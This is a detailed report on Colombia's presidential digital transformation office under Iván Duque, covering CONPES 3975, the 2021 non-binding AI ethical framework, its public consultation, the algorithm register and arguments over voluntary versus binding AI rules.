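# Víctor Muñoz and Colombia's presidential office for digital transformation, 2018–2022

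## The office, its head and the 2019 national policy

During the presidency of Iván Duque, from August 2018 to August 2022, an advisory office inside the Colombian presidency coordinated the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Its official name changed several times, so this report calls it "the digital transformation office" throughout. The office belonged to the Administrative Department of the Presidency (DAPRE), which runs the president's staff. Víctor Muñoz, an engineer and businessman, headed the office until February 2021, then became director of DAPRE and supervised the office in that role. The office took its main tasks on AI from CONPES's national policy of 8 November 2019, the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial*. Officials call the policy by its number, CONPES 3975. In 2021 the office published an ethical framework for AI,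 a non-binding guide meant mainly for public bodies.

### Muñoz's career

Muñoz came from the industry that a national digital policy would try to grow. Before 2018 he worked in outsourcing, the business of running call centres, back offices and IT for other companies. According to INCIBE's *Victor Munoz*, a profile from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, he trained as an industrial engineer at the Universidad Javeriana, specialised in telecommunications management and took an MBA at the Universidad de los Andes. He was a vice-president at Carvajal Tecnología y Servicios, in charge of outsourcing and sales, and president for Latin America of the multinational Comdata. The Inter-American Dialogue's *Victor Munoz* also lists seats on the boards of the software federation Fedesoft and the digital-industry chamber of ANDI, the national business association. The Berkman Klein Center, a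 Harvard institute where he is a faculty associate, names six start-ups he co-founded or backed, among them the online health service 1DOC3 and the polling firm Guarumo.

According to his profiles, Muñoz became the Colombian government's first chief information officer in 2018. The European Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a visiting fellow, describes the job as improving IT practice across government agencies. His title in the appointment decree is only *consejero presidencial* (presidential adviser).

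Muñoz's second post was much more senior. Diego Molano's resignation as director of DAPRE took effect on 5 February 2021, and Duque appointed Muñoz to replace him that day through *Decreto 133 de 2021* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2021). Within a week, Guzmán Rodríguez, Albarracín Caballero and Chaparro (2021), in *Medio de control de nulidad electoral contra el Decreto 133*, asked the Council of State, the highest administrative court, to annul the appointment under Law 581 of 2000, which reserves a share of senior public posts for women. Muñoz was still signing decrees as director that September.

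DAPRE's director ranks with ministers, and the European Council on Foreign Relations lists covid-19 vaccination, economic recovery and the peace agreements among the matters Muñoz led there. AI could only have been a small part of that job. Muñoz ran the digital transformation office for at most 30 of the 48 months of Duque's term. For the last 18, he oversaw it as DAPRE's director while other people did its daily work.

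These profiles come from institutions that hosted Muñoz or gave him a fellowship, and the subject usually supplies much of the text. They are decent evidence of his degrees and employers, but weaker evidence of how much credit he deserves for a policy. Aspen Digital's *Víctor Muñoz* describes him as leading the national policy on AI. The cover of that policy, CONPES 3975, lists the National Planning Department (DNP), the Ministry of Information Technologies and Communications (MinTIC) and DAPRE. The first two formally recommended it for approval. Muñoz may well have been its driving force, but officially his office was one of several partners.

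### The office's names and powers

The office's exact start date is unclear. In late August 2018, three weeks into Duque's term, Wade (2018) reported in *President Duque Creates Innovation Council, Plans Tech Modernization Law in September* that Duque had created an innovation council. This was quite possibly the same office, since *consejería* (adviser's office) is easy to translate as "council". The record is clearer from 8 February 2019, when the presidency's *Decreto 179 del 08 de febrero de 2019* set out DAPRE's structure, including a Consejería Presidencial para la Innovación y la Transformación Digital and a separate one for economic and strategic affairs. Four days later, Duque named Muñoz to head the digital office in *Decreto 196 de 2019* and Pedro Felipe Buitrago to head the economic one in *Decreto 208 de 2019*. The profiles date Muñoz's tenure from 2018, so the February decree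 probably reappointed him to a reorganised job.

Duque reorganised DAPRE again on 4 October 2019, in *Decreto 1784 de 2019*, to strengthen its coordination of state bodies and its tracking of the national development plan. By November the office had become the Consejería Presidencial para Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital, a name that added economic affairs to the digital brief. Earlier in 2019, in *Decreto 756 de 2019*, Duque had given Muñoz by name the president's seat on the board of the National Digital Government Agency. In December, *Decreto 2261 de 2019* assigned the seat to whoever held the renamed post.

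Duque last changed the office on 30 September 2021, when he issued *Decreto 1185 de 2021* to merge it with the office that tracked whether government bodies met the president's priorities. He justified the decree partly by a government austerity plan. The merged office, the Consejería Presidencial para la Transformación Digital y Gestión y Cumplimiento (digital transformation, management and compliance), was under the director of DAPRE. Muñoz signed the decree as DAPRE's director. María Lucía Villalba headed the merged office by January 2022.

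The merged office had 18 functions, nearly all of which consisted of advising, supporting, coordinating, proposing or reporting. It was to advise the president and the DAPRE director on innovation, digital transformation, the "fourth industrial revolution", electronic commerce and cybersecurity across the public administration. The fourth industrial revolution is the World Economic Forum's phrase for the spread of AI, robotics and connected devices, and it was common in Colombian policy of these years. None of the 18 functions mentions AI by name. The office was also to coordinate the agencies involved, follow up on their commitments and report to the president on their progress. The ninth function, issuing guidelines for public investment in technology, came closest to a power of command, but the office had to carry it out with the competent agencies.

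Duque did all of this by decree, using his constitutional power to reorganise the administration. Congress had passed no law establishing the office, so a later president could reorganise it just as easily. The legal notes to *Decreto 1784 de 2019* record its repeal by Decree 2647 of 2022, the year Duque left office.

### What a CONPES document can compel

CONPES is the National Council for Economic and Social Policy. Its members in 2019 included the president, the vice-president, the ministers and the head of DNP, the department that drafts the council's papers and tracks their execution. The papers take the council's name and a number. Each diagnoses a problem, sets objectives and assigns tasks to named public bodies, with dates and estimated costs.

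A CONPES document is not a law, and in the closing recommendations of CONPES 3975 the council "requests" (*solicitar*) action rather than ordering it. Among other things, it requests MinTIC to design an ethical framework and the presidency to coordinate regulatory trials. It also requests government bodies to prioritize the tasks in their spending, but the policy appropriates no money, and whether a body meets its targets depends on the funds available. The only obligation that applied regardless of funding was for each body to report its progress to DNP every six months. The policy sets no penalty for failure and places no duty on private companies.

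Its force was therefore political. The ministers who received the requests belonged to the council that made them, and an office close to the president could remind them of that. Muñoz's promotion to director of DAPRE probably helped. Under *Decreto 1784 de 2019*, the director attends both the cabinet and CONPES, so from February 2021 Muñoz had a standing place at the meetings where such papers are approved.

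### The diagnosis and the objectives of CONPES 3975

The case for the policy rests largely on international rankings. Colombia fell from 31st to 61st in the United Nations' e-government index between 2010 and 2018, and from third to ninth within the Americas. In a ranking of digital competitiveness by IMD, a Swiss business school, it slipped from 49th in 2014 to 58th of 63 countries in 2019. Rankings of this kind are relative, so a country can improve and still drop if others improve faster, which is more or less how CONPES reads the figures: progress had been real but slow. (The e-government decline also spans almost exactly the two terms of Duque's predecessor, Juan Manuel Santos, which can't have made it less attractive as an opening argument.)

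In a 2017 MinTIC survey of 3,011 firms, 66% had no person or department in charge of information technology. The most common reason, at about 70%, was that the business did not need one. About 88% did not use AI. These results suggest that much of the problem was that firms saw no need for the technology, which a government has limited power to change.

The policy's diagnosis is thinner on AI. Colombia had signed up to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2019 but had done nothing to implement them, and it ranked 19th of 25 countries in an index of readiness for automation by The Economist and the engineering company ABB. The policy also cites an estimate that AI could bring Colombia growth of at least 4.5% of GDP a year for ten years. That is hard to take at face value, since the whole economy usually grows by less than that. The risk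 the policy discusses most is the displacement of workers who do routine tasks.

Four objectives follow from the diagnosis:

1. reduce the barriers that keep companies and public bodies from adopting digital technology;
2. create the conditions for digital innovation in both sectors;
3. strengthen the skills of the workforce;
4. prepare Colombia for the economic and social changes that AI brings.

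The policy also contains 14 principles for developing AI in the country, and their order shows that it put growth first and treated ethics as one of the conditions for growth. The first principle is the creation of an AI market, and the second gives priority to innovations that create markets. The third requires evidence before any new regulation. Ethics and security come seventh, as challenges that the state should work out with companies and academics.

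### The tasks given to the presidency

The fourth objective has 21 actions. Twenty concern AI, at least loosely (including teacher training and data-sharing rules), and the last is a method for identifying other promising technologies. The presidency appears in 11 actions, in very different roles. The actions refer only to "the presidency", but the summary of CONPES 3975 includes the digital transformation office among the bodies that would take part.

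| Task | Lead | The presidency's role |
|---|---|---|
| Help for regulators setting up AI sandboxes | Presidency | Sole |
| Work plan for the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Presidency | Lead, with support from the government's delegates to the centre |
| International council of experts within the centre | Presidency | Lead, with the competent agencies |
| Ethical framework for AI | MinTIC | Joint |
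| Cybersecurity policy | DNP | Joint |
| Public data infrastructure | MinTIC | Joint |
| Standards for inclusive AI systems | MinTIC | Coordination |
| Trials of AI in public services and decisions | MinTIC | Coordination |
| Scheme to attract AI experts to Colombia | Colciencias, the science agency | Coordination |
| AI training for executives and technicians | MinTIC | Coordination |
| Plan for monitoring the OECD's AI recommendations | DNP | Support |

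A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under adapted rules for a limited time. The presidency was to design a technical assistance plan to help supervisory agencies set up their own AI sandboxes. The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, in Medellín, was a partnership with the World Economic Forum. The presidency's work plan was meant to make the centre a source of public policy, including ways to measure the effects of AI systems in Colombia. The council of foreign experts would advise the government from within the centre.

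The cybersecurity task included protecting users against adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker manipulates a system's data or inputs to make it go wrong. This AI component was fairly specialised for 2019.

CONPES was most demanding about the ethical framework. MinTIC and the presidency had to follow the OECD's principles and deal separately with the ethics of data, the ethics of algorithms and the conduct of the people who build and use AI. They also had to hold working groups with scientists and academics, and include "specific and concrete" mechanisms for putting each principle into practice. In its closing recommendations, CONPES addressed this request to MinTIC alone, but the presidency's office ended up publishing the framework.

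Outside the AI objective, the presidency had to coordinate sandboxes in finance, health, farming and government technology, draw up criteria for choosing investment funds, and identify high-impact digital projects across the administration.

### The money

CONPES 3975 was estimated to cost 121,619 million pesos from 2019 to 2022, roughly 36 million US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. The education ministry accounted for 55,424 million and MinTIC for 40,239 million, together nearly four-fifths of the total. The tax authority, which was building an electronic invoicing system, accounted for 15,272 million. The presidency's share was 1,884 million, about 1.5% of the total, or slightly more than half a million dollars over three years.

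These figures are indicative and cover all four objectives, with no separate total for AI. Several bodies have tasks but no money listed. Colciencias, for example, was to open a permanent line of funding for AI research, but its row in the budget is blank. Such bodies were presumably to pay for their tasks from their ordinary budgets, and the salaries of the president's advisers may likewise have come from DAPRE's. The 1.5% therefore understates how much work the office was supposed to do.

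The office was involved in more than half of the actions under the AI objective but had almost no money to carry them out, so most of the results would depend on other bodies' staff and budgets. This kind of coordination costs little and can work well while the president takes an interest. But if a ministry neglected a task, the office could only press the ministry or report the delay to the president, because it had neither the authority to compel the ministry nor the funds to do the job itself.

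## Writing the ethical framework, 2020–2021

CONPES 3975 requested an ethical framework for AI in November 2019. Armando Guío Español, a consultant affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote a draft alone. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, had commissioned it for the digital transformation office, and Muñoz was one of its three reviewers. The draft appeared in August 2020 as a document for discussion, with a notice that it did not represent the official views of the government or CAF.

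In *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, Guío Español (2020) argued that the country needed limits on AI before it spread further. Experience abroad showed that systems used in courts, policing and finance could discriminate, and similar systems could violate rights that the Colombian constitution protects. He thought the pandemic might also be speeding up automation in ways that harmed workers. He preferred ethical principles to regulation as a first step because they would disrupt innovation less. Officials could try them, collect evidence and then decide whether binding rules were justified. He expected later regulation to build on the same principles, so the choice of principles mattered even though they had no legal force.

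Guío Español took his regional examples from Argentina and Uruguay, and the draft contains no comparable case from Colombia. The Argentine province of Salta, with Microsoft's support, used data on 200,000 people in vulnerable areas to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout. Activists objected that this invaded privacy and did nothing about the causes. Uruguay's interior ministry bought PredPol, a program that forecasts crime, and within three years replaced it with simpler statistical tools that its own staff had built. Guío Español also repeated a call by the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, to suspend facial recognition in sensitive public settings, but he did not include this in the principles and tools he proposed.

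### The versions of 2021 and the publication date

Officials published later versions on three different websites, with no list of changes. The best record of the sequence is by Camacho Gutiérrez (2022), who studied the government's consultations on AI for Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group. It runs roughly as follows:

- August 2020: Guío Español's draft, on DAPRE's website.
- May or June 2021: a revised version. Its cover gives May, but the science ministry published it on 11 June and opened a consultation of its own.
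- October 2021: the final version, on a government website devoted to AI. It has four authors: Guío Español, Elena Tamayo, Pablo Gómez and María Paula Mujica.

CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), which officials call CONPES 4144, dates the framework to March 2021. October is the better date for the final text, because the science ministry was still collecting comments in June. The March date may refer to a "Version 1" that Camacho Gutiérrez lists under 2021 without a month. It may also come from confusion with the Presidencia de la República's *Directiva Presidencial 03 de 2021* (2021), issued on 15 March, which gave national public bodies guidelines on AI, cloud services, digital security and data.

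Some sources date the framework even earlier, to 2020. The Australian National University's library catalogue gives that year for the office's English translation, *Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (Consejería Presidencial para asuntos económicos y transformación digital, 2020). Ulrich Astaiza (2023), in *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio para la inteligencia*, cites the four-author text with the same year. Both dates presumably refer to the first draft.

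### What changed between the draft and the final text

Guío Español had written for companies as well as public bodies, but the final framework is narrower. A passage that Ulrich Astaiza quotes describes it as a "non-obligatory guide" for the national public sector. Ulrich Astaiza considers this too weak and wants Congress to pass a binding code with penalties. In *Pensamiento de diseño y marcos éticos para la Inteligencia Artificial*, Flórez Rojas (2023) likewise criticizes AI principles in general because they do not enforce themselves and breaking them brings no tangible sanction.

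The drafters also merged the principles of transparency and explanation, reducing the principles from ten to nine, and cut the tools from fifteen to eight, of which only the algorithm register was new. Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio, one of whom reviewed the draft and two of whom helped write the framework, describe the final contents in a 2021 research paper, *The Colombian case*. They report that three of the draft's tools became recommendations: education and research in AI ethics, the design of sustainable and trustworthy systems, and stronger ethics in human rights programmes.

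Five more of the draft's tools are missing from the final eight:

- algorithm auditing;
- differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics that reveals almost nothing about any one person in the data;
- personal data stores, which let individuals control who uses their information;
- a quick ethical test for new uses of data, such as whether an employee would accept the same use of a relative's data;
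- a model for the internal governance of AI.

Auditing was probably the most serious loss, because without audits the body that runs a system carries out nearly all the checks on it. Guío Español had noted that most audits were isolated efforts by academics and journalists, who often had to violate a company's terms of service to test its system, and he had called for more systematic and lawful methods.

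The drafters also removed the section on why Colombia needed a framework. When a public body proposes a regulation, Colombian rules require it to publish a memorandum explaining the regulation's purpose, background and likely impact. Whether this applies to non-binding guidance is debatable, but Camacho Gutiérrez used it as a standard, and she had already found the draft's justification thin. It did not identify the AI systems then operating in Colombia or explain which failings of existing law an ethical framework would correct. The drafters could have addressed both points in the later versions.

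### Nine principles in three dimensions

Guío Español advised the government to start from principles already in use elsewhere. He relied on a survey the Berkman Klein Center published in January 2020, in which privacy, responsibility, security, transparency, non-discrimination and human control were among the most common themes. He added principles on inclusion, children and social benefit.

Each principle applies in three dimensions. The ethics of data covers how people collect, label and use information. The ethics of algorithms covers how a system turns that information into results, and the ethics of practices covers the conduct of the people who design and run the system. Guío Español took this scheme from a 2016 paper by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo because he thought it suited practical judgements about current technology. The table summarises the 2020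 draft but combines transparency and explanation, as the final text does.

| Principle | Data | Algorithms | Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explanation | Disclose sources and purposes in terms people can follow | Disclose criteria, accuracy and error rates | Publish codes of conduct and say who does what |
| Privacy | Get consent for personal data unless the law exempts it; correct errors | Use only the personal data the system needs; avoid profiling | Assess effects on privacy; answer the people affected |
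| Human control | People set the rules for collection and processing | Algorithms guide decisions but do not take them, at least at first | A person can step into any automated conversation |
| Security | Keep data confidential and unaltered | Assess risks; never endanger a person | Use codes of conduct to rule out dangerous practices |
| Responsibility | Everyone who collects or processes data answers for it | Designers answer for the design, operators for results in use | Divide duties clearly within the team |
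| Non-discrimination | Check data for bias before use | Track errors by sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation | Involve a diverse group in design; be ready to withdraw discriminatory systems |
| Inclusion | Use representative data | Avoid variables that favour one group | Set up review committees; avoid casting women as digital assistants |
| Children's rights | Use children's data only in their best interests | Make systems that affect children understandable to them | Let children help evaluate systems; teach them about AI |
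| Social benefit | Give useful projects priority in access to public data | Show how results serve a recognised social purpose | Aim at the country's main social problems |

Under the draft, human control would loosen over time. At first, people would make every decision, using the system only for advice. Once the technology had matured in Colombia, systems could act with more autonomy, but people would still be able to intervene. The draft does not say how to judge whether the technology has matured, but it requires officials to consider the effect on jobs before they relax control.

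The principle of responsibility contains two rules that can conflict. The general rule makes designers, developers and operators jointly responsible for harm, unless someone shows that only one of them was at fault. Under the ethics of algorithms, however, the designer's responsibility ends when the system goes into use, and the operator is responsible for the results. A ministry that bought a faulty system could therefore cite the general rule against the company that sold it, and the company could cite the rule on algorithms in its defence. The guide was not binding, so who pays compensation would still depend on the courts and the civil code.

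Other principles require less than they first appear to. Social benefit includes lower costs and higher productivity, so almost any system a public body might buy would qualify. The transparency principle exempts information that would compromise a confidential business model. For "black box" systems, whose inner workings even experts cannot fully trace, it requires only an explanation of the system's aims, how it generally works and why people call it a black box. The explanation need not tell people why the system turned them down.

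### The eight tools

Muñoz and colleagues regard the tools as the framework's main advance, and say that no other policy document in Latin America offered concrete tools. Guío Español had insisted on their importance in the draft. He also warned there that no tool could guarantee success and that each organisation might need only some of them. He took most of the tools from foreign governments and researchers.

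Several of the draft's measures apply before a system goes into use. A privacy impact assessment identifies risks to personal data before anyone processes it. Data cleansing means tracking errors, standardising how staff enter information, checking accuracy and removing duplicates. These steps come from a blog post by Geotab, a vehicle-tracking company, partly about keeping customer records in order. The draft presents data cleansing as a remedy for prejudice as well as error, which seems optimistic, because a clean database can still contain records of biased decisions.

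Legitimacy assessment, from the World Wide Web Foundation, tests whether a public body can explain its procedure, trace who was responsible for each part and show that the results are fair. The body must also find and reduce false positives and false negatives, the two ways a yes-or-no prediction can be wrong. Ethical risk management follows a Singaporean model that ranks possible harms by likelihood and severity. Managers then monitor the system, review the controls periodically and make sure that knowledge is not lost when staff leave.

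Intelligent explanation is the idea that explanations are worth the burden they impose only in some cases. Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, the researchers who proposed it, contrasted a smart toaster, which need not explain why the bread is done, with a credit system, where society might accept less accuracy in return for proof that the system does not discriminate.

Internal codes of conduct set out what an organisation expects of its staff, including how they should prevent bias and who is liable for what. Algorithm assessment reviews the systems in use and how well each one follows the principles. It is modelled on a 2018 New Zealand report, which found that most government agencies there had no formal process for reviewing algorithms in operation. The algorithm register, which draws on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, makes some of this information public.

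### An illustration: adoption interviews

Adoption screening at the Colombian Family Welfare Institute (ICBF), the national adoption authority, is a demanding case for these tools. According to Muñoz and colleagues, the institute uses an AI system in the interviews its psychosocial teams hold to judge whether a person or family is suitable to adopt. They cite the system as an example of AI for social benefit but give no details of its inputs, outputs or errors. The following illustration therefore uses invented figures and does not describe what the institute did. In it, the system reads interview records and flags applicants who may be unsuitable, while the team makes the decision.

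The institute would start with a privacy impact assessment. Adoption interviews cover health, relationships and family history, and the files may contain information about children. Using children's data to find them a good home is arguably in their best interests. Using the adults' data is harder to reconcile with the framework, because under the draft, decision criteria should not rest on characteristics from a person's private sphere, and adoption interviews are largely about those characteristics. The institute could ask applicants for consent, but people who badly want a child are hardly free to refuse.

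Data cleansing would then remove mistakes and duplicates from the old files. But if past interviewers had been prejudiced against disabled applicants, the clean files would still contain their judgements, and the system would learn from them. The legitimacy assessment would have to detect this prejudice.

Suppose the institute tests the system on 1,000 past applicants, of whom the teams judged 100 unsuitable. The system flags 120 people, including 80 of those 100. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80/120, or 67%. Its recall, the share of unsuitable applicants it finds, is 80/100, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

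F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Guío Español wanted to require this score before any deployment, but he put it under the design of trustworthy systems, which the final text only recommends. The score also doesn't compare error rates between groups, which the principle of non-discrimination calls for. The system wrongly flagged 40 of the 900 suitable applicants. If 100 of the 900 have a disability and 20 of the 40 mistakes affect them, the error rate is 20% for disabled applicants and 2.5% for everyone else.

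Even then, the institute would only know how closely the system agreed with past interviewers. Some errors would be impossible to detect, because nobody can observe how a family would have raised a child it never received.

The risk assessment would rate both kinds of error as severe, because a false alarm could deny a good family the chance to adopt and a missed warning could put a child in danger. That is a strong reason to leave the decision with the team. Intelligent explanation would favour giving rejected applicants reasons, since the stakes are high, as they are in a credit decision. A code of conduct would establish who may overrule a flag and how to record it, and a periodic algorithm assessment would check whether staff actually overruled flags or simply followed them. The institute would also enter the system in the register. These steps would all be optional, and none would require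 an outside body to approve the system.

### The public consultation

The presidency opened the August 2020 draft to written comments on 20 August and closed the comment period on 7 October, according to an official reply that Camacho Gutiérrez cites. LATINNO's *Ethical Framework for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a Berlin database of citizen participation, dates the consultation from early 2020 to August, which is hard to reconcile with a draft that only came out in August. The consultation page later showed a new closing date of 11 June 2021, with no note of when or why officials had changed it.

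Public bodies, companies, academics, civil society and individual citizens submitted at least 273 comments. The education ministry, CAF, the Inter-American Development Bank and the Berkman Klein Center were among the organisers of six online expert sessions.

Camacho Gutiérrez judged the process largely by the government's own guidance, a 2017 DNP guide that divides a consultation into planning, execution, and analysis and response. Under the guide, officials should identify the groups affected, publish a timetable and respond to comments. She compared seven consultations on AI documents with this guidance, read the tables in which officials replied to comments, and interviewed twelve people from universities, companies, civil society and one government body. Karisma had taken part in the consultations, and its twelve interviewees cannot represent everyone who commented. The findings about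 missing documents and dates are firmer because they rest on what officials did or did not publish.

The written consultation was open to anyone, but officials published the draft as a scanned image. Readers could not search it or copy passages, and it was harder still for people with disabilities to use. Officials also did not use the single government portal for consultations. Camacho Gutiérrez searched the social media accounts of the agencies and their heads and found publicity for the draft on Muñoz's personal Twitter account.

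The expert sessions were even less well documented. Only the Berkman Klein Center's session has a reported attendance, of more than 25 experts, and a detailed summary, which is in English. The notes on the other sessions were brief, and officials did not publish dates, methods or participants' names for each session. Only one of the twelve interviewees had attended any session, the Berkman Klein Center's, which was by private invitation.

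Officials answered the written comments in a long spreadsheet that mixed replies on the framework with replies on a separate proposal for regulatory sandboxes. They thanked people, accepted some points and rejected others, but they did not analyse the comments as a whole or show which ones had changed the text. Interviewees who had read the replies thought officials were mainly defending the draft, and one said that "an Excel is not dialogue". Some of the comments were just as critical. One commenter complained that a single consultant had written the draft for an international lender under officials' supervision, and called the result a monologue.

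Muñoz and colleagues, by contrast, call the process collaborative governance, in which public and private participants jointly decide on goals and means. They say that each session reached conclusions that the drafters then put into the framework. In a session with companies, regulators learned where particular tools might hinder innovation. In another, university representatives stressed the need to teach ethics in AI courses.

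Their account may be true, and the text certainly changed after the consultation. But they do not link any change to a particular session, and their clearest example gives their account little support, because Guío Español had already proposed education in AI ethics, including a school curriculum from MIT, in the draft that the universities were discussing. Businesses might have asked for the move from companies to public bodies and the removal of auditing, though there is no evidence that they did. A published list of changes, with the comment or session behind each one, would have shown whether their account is right.

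## The task force, the algorithm register and the expert mission, 2020–2022

The ethical framework carried no penalties, so the office needed other ways to get public bodies to follow it. From 2020 it proposed a specialist team inside the presidency, a public register of AI systems and supervised trials of new technology, and in 2021 it brought in a group of outside experts. Nearly all of these measures relied on goodwill, and there is little evidence that they changed how public bodies used AI.

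### The AI task force

In November 2020 Guío Español wrote another paper for CAF and the office, proposing an AI task force. The team would work within the presidency, carry out the national AI policy and help other public bodies use AI. According to *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (OECD and CAF, 2022), the proposed members were an expert in AI policy, a data scientist, an ethicist, a specialist in international relations and some researchers.

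Muñoz and colleagues write that the ethicist would make sure the team's projects used AI ethically. The ethicist could also assess each system's risks, decide how much human intervention its decisions needed, manage the training and selection of models, monitor them in use and improve the channels for feedback. Some of these duties conflict, because an ethicist who had helped select a model would later have to judge whether it was working properly. The ethicist would also belong to a team whose purpose was to spread AI through the government, and so might catch problems early but would find it hard to stop a project that colleagues wanted.

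The task force probably never started work. Muñoz and colleagues list "the hiring of an ethicist" among the tools that Colombia had already used, but a few pages later they write that the country "is launching" the task force. They name no members. In early 2022, OECD and CAF still referred to a "proposed design". Camacho Gutiérrez lists the paper as officially published but reports that nobody knew what had become of the consultation on it. *Recomendaciones para el desarrollo y fortalecimiento de la IA en Colombia* (Gómez Ayerbe, Mujica and colleagues, July 2022) credits two of the office's advisers with work on the expert mission's closing document, but it does not credit an ethicist or a task force.

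None of these accounts describes anything the task force did. OECD and CAF mention an "AI Office" that used the government's monitoring tools, and this may have been the task force under another name. More probably, the presidential office's ordinary advisers did whatever work there was and the separate team remained a proposal, though staffing records could show otherwise.

### The algorithm register

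The register, modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, got further. According to Muñoz and colleagues, the entry for each AI project was to contain:

- a short description of the project;
- an explanation of how it uses AI;
- its ethical risks and how the public body is reducing them;
- how the body prevents discrimination;
- contact details for the body in charge.

Muñoz and colleagues write in one place that all public bodies using AI "must" report their algorithms, and in another that the framework encourages them to. The second is presumably right, since the framework was non-binding.

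OECD and CAF describe a public dashboard on the government's AI website, where citizens could see how the state used AI and how projects applied the ethical principles. This was probably the published register. fAIr LAC, an Inter-American Development Bank programme for the responsible use of AI, helped design and build the dashboard. Officials used a second dashboard to track the progress of AI projects, and a system called SisCONPES to track the tasks in the 2019 policy. OECD and CAF treat Colombia as the exception in a region with almost no monitoring of this kind. But Colombian officials supplied some of the information OECD and CAF used, and CAF had commissioned the first draft of the framework.

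Neither Muñoz and colleagues nor OECD and CAF give the number of systems in the register, and fAIr LAC publishes no figures. A count would be hard to interpret without an estimate of how many AI systems the state was running, because a short register could mean little use of AI or little reporting. The first two accounts date from Duque's term, so they cannot show whether anyone maintained the register after August 2022. Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Uso responsable de la IA*, an ethics guide for public bodies from the term of Duque's successor, Gustavo Petro, suggests that the presidency stayed interested in the subject, but it doesn't show what happened to the register.

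The members of the expert mission found it difficult to learn about AI projects in Colombia, whether public or private. Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues report that the government's dashboard had helped to simplify some descriptions, but that most of the material was still very technical. Several of the people Camacho Gutiérrez interviewed complained that the public had no information on how systems such as BETO, Sofía and Océano worked or affected people's rights. They may not have known about the dashboard, but if interested specialists had not heard of it, it was doing little for transparency.

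### The argument for voluntary compliance

Muñoz and colleagues defend the framework as soft law, meaning official guidance that carries no legal penalty. They argue that officials can adopt guidance through simpler procedures than a law requires and revise it as the technology changes, and that organisations are more willing to use AI when they do not fear sanctions. Once public bodies have followed the guidance for a while, companies may find it credible enough to adopt something similar.

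They also argue that companies build most AI systems and understand them better than regulators do, so a government that works with companies can learn where it needs to intervene, ideally before anyone suffers harm. The companies benefit too, because they avoid spending money on products that later rules would prohibit.

They argue that publicity would lead public bodies to comply. A body whose register entry shows poor practice risks its reputation, so public bodies start competing to behave well. Citizens can use the contact details to ask questions or object, which forces officials to justify their systems even though nobody can penalise them.

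The claim about speed is only partly convincing, since 14 months passed between the first draft and the final text even without Congress being involved. The competition is harder to believe in, because each body writes its own entry and Muñoz and colleagues describe no outside check on it. A ministry that leaves out a troublesome system looks the same as one with no AI. Public bodies also rarely lose users to each other: a taxpayer who distrusts the tax authority's software cannot file a return somewhere else. In 2025, the next national AI policy still called for mechanisms to verify compliance, according to Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Infografia CONPES4144* (2025).

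Muñoz and colleagues defend voluntary rules but also present much of the case against them. They cite research that found no evidence that codes of ethics influence software developers' decisions, and they warn of "ethics washing", in which principles multiply while unethical uses of AI continue. They concede that some of the framework's principles lack methods for acting on them, and that nobody has settled what an ethical AI system is. They recommend that companies try out the framework in a controlled setting, so that the government can write a version for the private sector. Their last recommendation, oddly, is that Colombia take "sturdier action when regulating AI".

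The most direct evidence comes from Camacho Gutiérrez, who asked several people in the private sector whether documents such as the framework had affected their work, including projects with public bodies. They said the framework had neither interested nor worried them, mainly because they did not understand what the government wanted from it. Several were already discussing the ethics and fairness of algorithms within their organisations, on their own initiative. The sample is small, but the answers fit the claim that soft law deters nobody. They also gave no sign that the framework had changed what these people did.

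fAIr LAC names one project under the heading of implementing the framework. It helped the Department of Social Prosperity analyse a system that looks for anomalies when officials verify documents for cash transfers, and set measures for using it responsibly. It reports no results.

### Calls for binding rules

Ulrich Astaiza bases his case for a binding code on the idea of a defective algorithm, one that does what its programmer intended but produces results that violate the constitution or the law. In his view, a failure to build fundamental rights into a program should count as a defect, and public and private bodies could be liable for it. He would regulate people who work on AI on the model of Colombia's disciplinary code for lawyers, which has penalties ranging from a reprimand to the loss of the right to practise. He would have the high courts develop rules for deciding disputes.

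This would fix the framework's weakest point, but the analogy with lawyers is shaky. A lawyer who loses a licence cannot practise, but many people who build AI systems don't need a licence, and some work for foreign suppliers that a Colombian tribunal would struggle to reach. A code for developers could also fail to cover an official who buys a well-designed system and uses it badly. Ulrich Astaiza overstates the legal vacuum, because Colombia's data protection law of 2012 already applied to personal data in AI systems.

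Other Colombian scholars were more concerned with what the existing law meant. Flórez Rojas and Vargas Leal (2020), in *El impacto de herramientas de inteligencia artificial*, examined three systems introduced in the public sector as AI tools. They wanted lawyers and regulators to have an important role in developing the technology, and hoped to start a discussion of how Colombian law was adapting to it. The academics Camacho Gutiérrez interviewed could not tell whether the government's AI documents created new duties, or for whom. She also quotes the legal scholar Daniel Castaño, who attributes the main practical problems of digital ethics to confusion about its non-binding nature. Some public comments on the framework favored binding rules, while others favored self-regulation. Petro's government eventually chose legislation, and in May 2025 it filed Minciencias' bill, *Por medio del cual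 se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*.

Duque could have gone further than voluntary guidance without Congress, because a president can give instructions to the bodies under him. He could have ordered them to register their AI systems and assess each one before using it.

### The presidential directive of March 2021

Duque came closest to such an order with *Directiva Presidencial 03*, which contained guidelines on cloud services, AI, digital security and data. A directive has more authority over officials than a voluntary guide, although its guidelines may still be only advice.

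It is uncertain how much the directive required of agencies on AI. Muñoz and colleagues had good reason to cite a firm duty to follow the framework, but they do not mention the directive. Camacho Gutiérrez names it only to explain why she leaves it out of her study, and does not describe what agencies had to do. The office had stated in January 2022 that a document of this legal rank required neither advance publication nor public comment. Citizens therefore could not comment on the directive, which officials might have to obey, although they could comment on the non-binding guidance.

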